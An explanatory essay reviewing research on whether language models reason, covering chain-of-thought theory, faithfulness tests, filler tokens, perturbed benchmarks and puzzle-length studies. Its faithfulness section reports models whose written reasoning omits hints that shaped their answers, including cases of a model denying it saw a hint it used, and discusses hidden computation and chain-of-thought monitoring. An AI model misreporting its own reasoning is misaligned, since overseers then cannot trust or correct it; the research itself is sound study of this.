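TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side guarantees that such a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. In the proof, each token stands for one step of the machine, and the transformer uses earlier tokens to reconstruct the machine's memory. The right side means that anything a transformer computes this way can be computed with at most about t(n) + log n memory.

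In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) also conclude that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without. Experiments on small tasks support this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports tests on four arithmetic problems, three of which had to be done in sequence. Transformers succeeded on those three only when they wrote out the steps.

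The theory describes only what a network could do, and it has other limits as evidence about real models. The claim that writing out steps lets a transformer solve more problems depends on conjectures about complexity that are widely believed but unproven. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens). The theorems concern problems that grow without limit, but GSM8K problems take at most eight steps and large models have dozens of layers. The theory therefore does not show that a model must write anything down to solve a GSM8K problem.

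### Do the answers depend on the steps?

Three claims about written steps are easy to confuse. The first is that writing them improves the answers, which scores show for arithmetic. The second is that the answers depend on the content of the steps. The third is that the steps accurately describe the model's computation, which researchers call faithfulness. A model could settle on an answer first and then write steps to support it, in which case the steps would have no influence on the answer.

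In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. On three sets of elementary science questions, the model's answer after the full chain differed from its answer without any steps less than 10 per cent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the two answers differed more than 60 per cent of the time.

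In another test, the researchers planted a mistake in one sentence of the model's written steps and let it continue. In one example, the answer clearly depended on the steps. The problem states that 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 per cent of the population. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the steps, the model carried the wrong figure forward, arrived at 6 per cent and chose 4.67 per cent from the options.

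A model's answers can depend on the steps it writes even when those steps barely improve accuracy. On LogiQA, a benchmark of logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only test where the answers depended more on the steps. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, writing steps lowered accuracy from 71 to 66 per cent.

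The best predictor of how much the model depended on its written steps was whether it could answer correctly without them. It got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right with or without steps, but on AQuA, writing them raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent. Lanham and colleagues tested this explanation on addition problems, varying the difficulty by changing how many numbers there were to add. Models gave the same answer with and without steps more often when the sums were easier and when the models were larger. On seven of the eight original tests, writing steps also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

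The written steps are most informative when the problem is hard for the model that wrote them. As models improve, a given problem becomes easier for them and the steps become less informative. A chain of thought for a new and difficult proof may therefore deserve more trust than one for a school exercise, even from the same model. But Lanham and colleagues had no independent view of the model's internal process. They measured the answer's dependence on the written steps, which is necessary but not sufficient for the steps to be faithful.

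Reasoning models write much longer chains, and much of the text appears to be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that tested leading open reasoning models on benchmark mathematics questions. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, and removing half of the steps barely lowered performance. These results show that not every step is needed to reach the answer. They are much weaker evidence that the models don't reason, because careful reasoning can include steps that don't change the answer, such as checking a correct sum a second time.

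### Dots and irrelevant steps

Wei and colleagues had found that rows of dots were no substitute for written steps, and Lanham and colleagues found the same in 2023. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model could nevertheless learn to use the dots. They trained a transformer with only 34 million parameters and four layers on a puzzle called 3SUM. In a simple version, the task is to determine whether any three two-digit strings in a list add up to a multiple of ten in each position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

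On harder versions of this puzzle, the model had low accuracy when it answered immediately but reached 100 per cent when it produced dots first. On a second artificial task, it reached 94 per cent with dots. The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. In 3SUM, the network can add a different pair of strings at each dot, in parallel, and then look for a match.

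Dots are a poor replacement for words in other respects. Pfau and colleagues had to train the model on examples whose steps were already split into parallel pieces. Ordinary chains of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones, didn't teach it to use dots. Dots also leave a transformer within TC⁰, so if the standard conjectures hold, no polynomial number of dots will let it track the five cups through lists of arbitrary length, whereas written steps will.

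The finding still undermines the inference that tokens must be meaningful if they improve a model's answers, and it has since been extended beyond toy models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an investigation from December 2025, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics without letting it write any steps. Adding filler, such as a count from 1 upwards, raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent. Models from before 2024 had shown no such benefit, so the results of the early controls with dots were correct for models of that time but no longer apply to current ones.

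*Reading Between the Dots*, from 2026, reports more direct evidence from two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the researchers swapped a model's stored internal state at the filler positions between two questions, the answers swapped too. The models were therefore doing work at those positions that was not visible in the text. But a gain of six points is small compared with the gains from written steps, so most of what the steps contribute on hard problems must come from something other than this hidden work.

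Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University went further in 2025 by training models on incorrect or irrelevant steps. According to Quanta Magazine, replacing all the correct steps with these did not lower performance on a formal reasoning task. A model that the laboratory trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution. These results show that a model can learn to answer well after writing nonsense, but not that a model that writes sensible steps makes no use of their content. Similarly, Pfau's experiment with dots doesn't show that o1 could have reached its answers without writing words.

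### Do the steps say what the model computes?

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested faithfulness by biasing prompts towards a particular answer, for instance by arranging the solved examples so that the right option was always (A). According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the pattern. This is the clearest kind of unfaithfulness, because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer and can see that the explanation omits it.

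Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025, inserting hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model often did not mention the hint in its chain of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from tests on reasoning models in which the model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but had demonstrably used one.

A denial of this sort is false, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be faithful. Every explanation omits something, and a pupil who is told the answer and then works through the problem has still done the working. The hint tests are therefore good evidence that chains of thought are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the steps they do include are made up. Incompleteness is still a problem for anyone trying to detect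 when a model has been influenced by something it shouldn't be.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe in *State over Tokens* how written steps could be essential to an answer without showing how the model reached it. They imagine a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person needs for the next interval, but it needn't show the mental arithmetic behind each word, and the person might use private abbreviations.

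Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program that computes 42 this way needs the five numbers before it, but those numbers don't explain how it got 42 because they leave out the rule. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The program could use this record just as well, but the record would mislead anyone else who read it.

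The whiteboard comparison leaves out that a transformer writing a new token can also draw on its internal work at earlier positions, which is how it can use dots. A private code is so far mostly a possibility. When Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the chains of thought, accuracy hardly changed on almost all of the tests, so the benefit came from what the words said and not from a hidden pattern in the phrasing. But that was one model from 2023, before developers trained models heavily on problem-solving. Levy and colleagues are right that some training methods reward only the final answer, whether or not the steps are accurate, but they go too far in saying without qualification that the steps are not a faithful explanation. The experiments show that steps are sometimes unfaithful, and more often on some tasks than on others.

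OpenAI hoped to "read the mind" of o1 by monitoring its chain of thought, "assuming it is faithful and legible". It chose not to train the chain to follow company policy or please users, because the model might then learn to write acceptable steps and hide the others. This removes one incentive to mislead, though it doesn't give the model an incentive to be accurate. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning would encourage faithful chains.

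### Retrieval or human-like reasoning?

Kambhampati offers the hypothesis of "approximate retrieval" to explain both the strange steps and the good answers. He compares a model's steps to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. Related words may help, but the choice of words barely matters as long as they bring something useful to mind. On this account, the steps add text to the model's input that makes a good answer more probable, and the model assembles that answer from the many solutions in its training data. He adds that describing a solution step by step should be harder for a language model than guessing it.

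The Arizona State experiments fit this picture well, but other results don't. PaLM got 17.9 per cent of GSM8K problems right when it answered directly and 56.9 per cent when it wrote out steps. Changing one number in an algebra solution could change the answer, so what the steps said mattered there. The theory of transformers gives another reason to doubt this picture, because a model that can reliably follow a long series of rearrangements has to carry the intermediate results in its written tokens in some form.

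Kambhampati can reply that a model may retrieve each step too, by imitating similar steps in its training data, without having learned a general procedure. This version of the argument is harder to refute, but retrieving each step is also closer to what many people would call reasoning. If the argument is right, models will fail once a problem needs more steps than their training prepared them for. Researchers at Apple tested this in 2025 with puzzles of increasing length.

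A different problem with Bubeck's view that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would is that outsiders can't read the model's raw chain of thought. Asked how the model had produced its proof on the unit distance problem, he said OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to read, but the company had released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The summary can help a mathematician follow the argument, but it can't show whether the model arrived at the argument in the same way. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private, so outside researchers do much of their work on open models. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

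## What happened when familiar problems were changed?

A perturbation test changes details of a known problem that shouldn't matter to someone who can solve it, and checks whether the score stays the same. If a sum about 23 apples is changed to use 31 pears, a pupil who understands it can still solve it, but a system that has only memorised the original can't. HANS applied this idea to sentence pairs in 2019, and from 2023 researchers used it on the much larger models that were by then scoring well on reasoning tests.

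Scores fell, often by a lot. But a score can also drop because the change made the problem harder for anybody, because the model misread the new instructions, or, on a short test, by chance. Most arguments over these tests have been about whether such explanations fully account for the drops.

### Old tasks, new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed a convention in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In 27 + 36, the final digits, 7 and 6, add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four units, so the last digit of the answer is 4 and the 1 is carried. The first digit is then 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which makes the answer 64, compared with 63 in base 10. Anyone who understands carrying only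 has to carry at nine instead of ten.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4, when it wrote out its steps, got 98.2 per cent of 1,000 sums right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, because it could name the next number in base 9 in 90 per cent of cases. How common a base is seems to have mattered more than how close it is to 10, since GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2 per cent) and base 16 (74.0 per cent), which programmers use a lot, than in bases 9 and 11.

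Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4's score on logic problems fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when the premises contradicted common sense. Its score on predicting what short programs would do fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent when lists started at position 1 instead of 0. It could tell legal chess openings from illegal ones 87.8 per cent of the time, but only 53.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped places.

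GPT-4's base-9 score can't all come from reciting base-10 answers or from guessing, which almost never gives the right two-digit sum. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite. When they put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose to 88.4 per cent in base 9 and 99.9 per cent in base 8. Sixteen examples cover a tiny share of the thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 probably already had a usable method that the instruction alone didn't reliably bring out.

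### The analogy dispute

Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. If abcd becomes abce, for example, most people change ijkl to ijkm. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

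However, the web contains a lot of text in alphabetical order. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, disputed the conclusion and showed that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then gave altered puzzles to people as well as models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new order above each puzzle. People did about as well with these alphabets as with the usual one, but the models did much worse with them. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4 per cent of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 solved 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 solved 45.2 per cent.

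The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles. When the solver also had to apply the rule to a different kind of string, such as one with every letter doubled, people scored only 35.8 per cent and GPT-4 scored 27.1 per cent. On these puzzles, symbols lowered people's scores too.

Lewis and Mitchell got a clearer result from grids of digits in which the solver fills in a blank. Webb and colleagues, who invented the task, always put the blank at the bottom right. GPT-4 solved 81.0 per cent of these grids and people solved 71.5 per cent. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4's score fell to 47.7 per cent and people's rose to 77.1 per cent. Moving the blank evidently didn't make the grids harder for people, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's score or people's.

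Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled alphabets tested counting. One of these alphabets began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, and later contained q, a, h, v, g, m. If qahv becomes qahm, the last letter has moved forward two places, so kwbf should become kwbt. The solver has to know each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly.

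When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to look up positions without being told to, and it did about as well as people. It also made some of the same mistakes. In 46 per cent of its errors, it had applied a simpler rule that fitted the example, compared with 39 per cent of the errors made by people in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

Webb and colleagues removed the obstacle they had named, and GPT-4's score rose. But they had told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, whereas with code it usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the written steps. The test with code was also small, at 120 problems.

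Results from recent models have settled part of the dispute. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran Webb's shuffled-alphabet problems on five models in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.2 per cent when the letters were one place apart and 97.3 per cent when they were two places apart. People had scored 51.5 per cent on the two-place problems. Three of the other four models also beat that figure, but GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 29.5 per cent. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so GLM-5.3 may be bad at these puzzles in any alphabet. The omission hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which could have scored less than 3 points higher on the ordinary alphabet.

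### Planning without the familiar names

Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI planning, involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. PlanBench, a 2022 benchmark by Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, includes 600 such problems with three to five blocks. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but replaces the familiar names, so that nothing in the text suggests blocks or stacking. A conventional planning program solves all 600 problems in either version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

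In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems, about 35 per cent, and one of the disguised ones. They also gave it a dictionary for translating the strange names back into the ordinary ones. GPT-4 is good at translating, so if it could combine translating with planning, it should have got back to about 35 per cent, but it reached 10 per cent.

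o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 587 of the ordinary problems and 317 of the disguised ones. The researchers worried that Mystery Blocksworld itself might have entered the training data, so they made another version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 224 of those. Valmeekam and colleagues had regarded earlier models as retrieving approximate answers. They wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", though not a robust one.

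The o1-preview result is evidence both for and against planning. The model lost more than half its score when only the names changed, and a planner's score shouldn't depend on names. But it also solved 224 problems in which the names gave no help, and earlier models had solved almost none of those.

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, many far larger than PlanBench's, and used a program to check every plan. They then replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

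| System | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks after the problems were changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6 per cent fewer. Results on PlanBench itself are also uneven. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent on four PlanBench sets that included Mystery Blocksworld, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent, with scores that varied widely from set to set.

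### School mathematics, rewritten

The plainest way to find out whether a model has memorised a test is to write a new one like it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems on which chain-of-thought prompting made its name. Their GSM1k has 1,205 new problems, all written by people without help from a language model. In one of them, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know the price at which selling them would make him $24. (The answer is $44.)

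The researchers took care to make the two tests equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems.

Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had partly memorised them. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude, dropped little or not at all. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that dropped by 6 per cent, solved more than half of the new problems. So contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not explain most of what the models could do.

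Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study mostly by researchers at Apple, made changes that went further. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. In a second test they added a clause that sounds relevant and isn't. One altered item goes like this:

- Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday.
- On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average.
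- How many kiwis does Oliver have?

The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the five small kiwis still count toward the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
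| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Adding the irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy, and for some it did so even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

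In 2025 Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that several of the reported drops were within the variation expected by chance. If a model has probability p of solving each of n independent problems, the standard deviation of its score is √(np(1−p)). For 100 problems and p = 0.93, that is about 2.6 points. o1-preview's drop from 96.0 to 92.7 is therefore unremarkable. Gemma's drop of 7.9 points is about two standard deviations, which is borderline. But chance does not explain the effect of the irrelevant clauses, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, more than six standard deviations.

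Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, a system that has truly understood a problem solves every renamed version every time, not with a 93 per cent probability, and one that sometimes fails hasn't understood. This is a demanding standard, though they allow that people also slip, very rarely, on sums this easy. A varying score shows that a model is unreliable, but not whether it lacks a method or has one and makes mistakes in applying it.

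The irrelevant clauses are stronger evidence, but the study gives no human scores for them. School problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, and a pupil who has learned this might well subtract the five kiwis. Some items are also arguably unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question includes it.

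Later work suggests that stronger models are less easily distracted. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which used the same 100 problems, irrelevant context made only GPT-4o-mini collapse, not newer models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts and the added text differed from Apple's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

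Other changes still lower models' scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one kind of typing error cut GPT-4o's score on 100 GSM8K problems from 90 to 70 per cent, even when it wrote out its steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models that did worse on competition problems after researchers reworded them, renamed the variables or added distractions. These examples show that such failures still occur, but not how common they are. The failures may now occur mainly on problems harder than school mathematics, which are closer to the limit of what models can solve.

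### Small models with known training data

None of these researchers knew what the models had been trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models from scratch, mostly on two operations with letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem combines two operations, and the model writes out the intermediate string.

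The models were right 100 per cent of the time on combinations they had trained on. The researchers then trained on three combinations and left out the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. The models had seen both operations many times, but they were right 0.01 per cent of the time on the new combination. They wrote the correct intermediate string and then gave the wrong answer.

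In another test, the models had learned to do the two operations in one order and were asked to do them in reverse. They wrote the steps in the order they had learned but still got the right answer, because either order gives the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN). Checking only the answers would have missed that the steps were in the wrong order.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a chain of thought works only so far as a problem resembles the training data, whatever the size of the model. They support this with a theorem:

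R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected error on the test, R_train is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error. Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 to 1, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem limits how badly a model can do when Δ is small. If the two sets of problems don't overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out. Because the theorem doesn't show that a model must do badly when Δ is large, the case for the "mirage" depends on the experiments.

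The study is good evidence that a system can produce correct-looking steps without having learned a general procedure, but it's weak evidence that Gemini or GPT-5.4 is such a system. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers report the same pattern in existing models with 8 and 14 billion, which is still small. The narrowness of the training is a bigger problem than the size of the models. A model trained on only two operations is unlikely to learn how to combine operations in general, whereas commercial models are trained on an enormous variety of them. The small models also picked up an unseen combination quickly once about 0.015 per cent of the training data contained examples of it.

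### What counts as unfamiliar?

An out-of-distribution test uses items that differ systematically from the system's training data. Zhao and colleagues could identify which of their items qualified. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model, because the training data are secret. Base-9 addition is rare on the web but not absent, and Wu and colleagues point out that the training data may also include some of their other altered tasks. If so, the true gap is larger than the one they measured.

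A perturbation test also becomes less novel once it is published, because later models may train on it. Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 whose training data included material from after Hodel and West published their shuffled alphabet, so they repeated the test with a new alphabet. GPT-4 scored nearly the same. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score could be partly due to earlier exposure.

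Even newly generated problems can have a familiar structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it often recognised a planning domain, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, from its structure when every name had been replaced with a random string. It did this in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, replacing the names reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

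Secrecy about training data makes passes harder to interpret than failures. A model may pass because it saw the altered problems in training, but if it saw them and still failed, the failure is even stronger evidence against reasoning.

### What a partial drop means

Irrelevant changes to a problem would not affect the score of a model that reasoned perfectly, while a model that only recited answers would do no better than chance on the changed version. Most of the results fall between these extremes, as do people's.

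In the psychologist Peter Wason's famous card problem, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and the task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, which most people get wrong. Most people solve the problem when the cards stand for drinkers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, although the logic is the same. Psychologists have written easier versions of many such problems, as *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* describes, and people do better on them. Few would conclude that people who fail the original versions can't reason.

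A drop in a model's score is therefore hard to interpret until someone tests people on the same change. Moving the blank in the digit grids didn't make them any harder for people, so GPT-4's drop there is strong evidence against it. The wider spacing in the shuffled alphabets made the puzzles harder for people too, so the drop there is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues had no human scores for the base-9 sums, but they supposed that people might do worse in a hurry and could adapt given enough time.

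A further check is whether extra effort makes up for unfamiliarity. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought when the planning tasks had random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved 94 per cent as many tasks as it did with familiar names. A person planning with meaningless names would probably also take longer and make a few more mistakes. That comparison is much harder to use in defence of GPT-4.1, which solved 20 tasks with familiar names and none with random ones.

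## Does failure on longer puzzles show that reasoning is absent?

Another way to tell a general method from memorised answers is to make a problem longer without changing its rules. A pupil who can add three-digit numbers can also add ten-digit ones, with more effort and perhaps a slip. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this on reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). The Apple team, which overlapped with the one behind GSM-Symbolic, found that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were long enough, and suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers covered the paper within days, and many people disagreed with it.

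The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

- **Tower of Hanoi:** a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into the one empty space, and never move backwards.
- **River Crossing:** actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
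- **Blocks World:** a version of the block-stacking exercise in PlanBench.

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. Some also included OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

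On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a built-in limit.

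In a further test, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. This should have helped a lot if the models' difficulty lay in finding a method, but their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

### How small errors add up

To move N disks in the Tower of Hanoi, you first move the top N − 1 disks out of the way, then move the largest disk, then put the N − 1 disks back on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then

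T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, which gives T(N) = 2ᴺ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks and 32,767 with fifteen. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of its other moves, and never corrects an error, its chance of solving the puzzle is p raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
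| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so even a small, steady error rate makes accuracy drop sharply as disks are added. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, complained that Apple's study had left out this baseline.

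The baseline fits some of Apple's results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles. If independent slips caused all its failures, it made about 99.3 per cent of its moves correctly and should have solved about 3 per cent of the 9-disk puzzles. With 25 attempts, a 3 per cent success rate is hard to distinguish from the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported at nine disks.

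A constant error rate doesn't explain other results. In River Crossing with three pairs, the shortest solution has 11 moves, so a model that got each move right 99.3 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle 93 per cent of the time. The models mostly failed, often by the fourth move. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would also come at about the same point in any long puzzle, but Claude sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Nor does a constant error rate explain why a model would write less when a puzzle gets harder.

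Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that randomness causes the failures. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers removed this randomness from R1, it did slightly worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but slips are still possible, because a model can make mistakes at unpredictable points even when its output isn't random.

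The arithmetic also does not show why a system makes errors. The same curve would result if the system understood the procedure and occasionally lost its place, or if it had no procedure and imitated one with 99.3 per cent accuracy.

### Was there room for the answer?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke. It is a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. After it had spread widely, Alex Lawsen explained, according to The Decoder, that he had never meant it as a real rebuttal and that it was full of errors. Some of its points are still right, and the corrected version is a fair guide to the objections.

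One objection is that the answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit, so failing to produce it shows nothing about reasoning. But a 12-disk solution fits within the limit, and an 8-disk solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Gary Marcus made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen concedes in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit. Apple's researchers dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks from a later version of their paper but kept their conclusion.

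Lawsen's fallback argument was that the models stopped early because they judged the answer too long. Lawrence Chan's *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* offers some evidence for this. Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and read the output. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote out a wrong list of moves without working through it. Lawsen's explanation accounts for the shrinking chains of thought much better than a built-in limit does. It may also account for Claude's early mistakes with twelve disks, but it doesn't explain the failures at eight.

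Two papers suggest that the length of the answer is not the main reason models fail on longer puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, continuing each time from its last position. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on, mostly because they cycled through legal moves without reaching the solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that token limits were not the main cause, since no answer in its Tower of Hanoi tests reached the limit.

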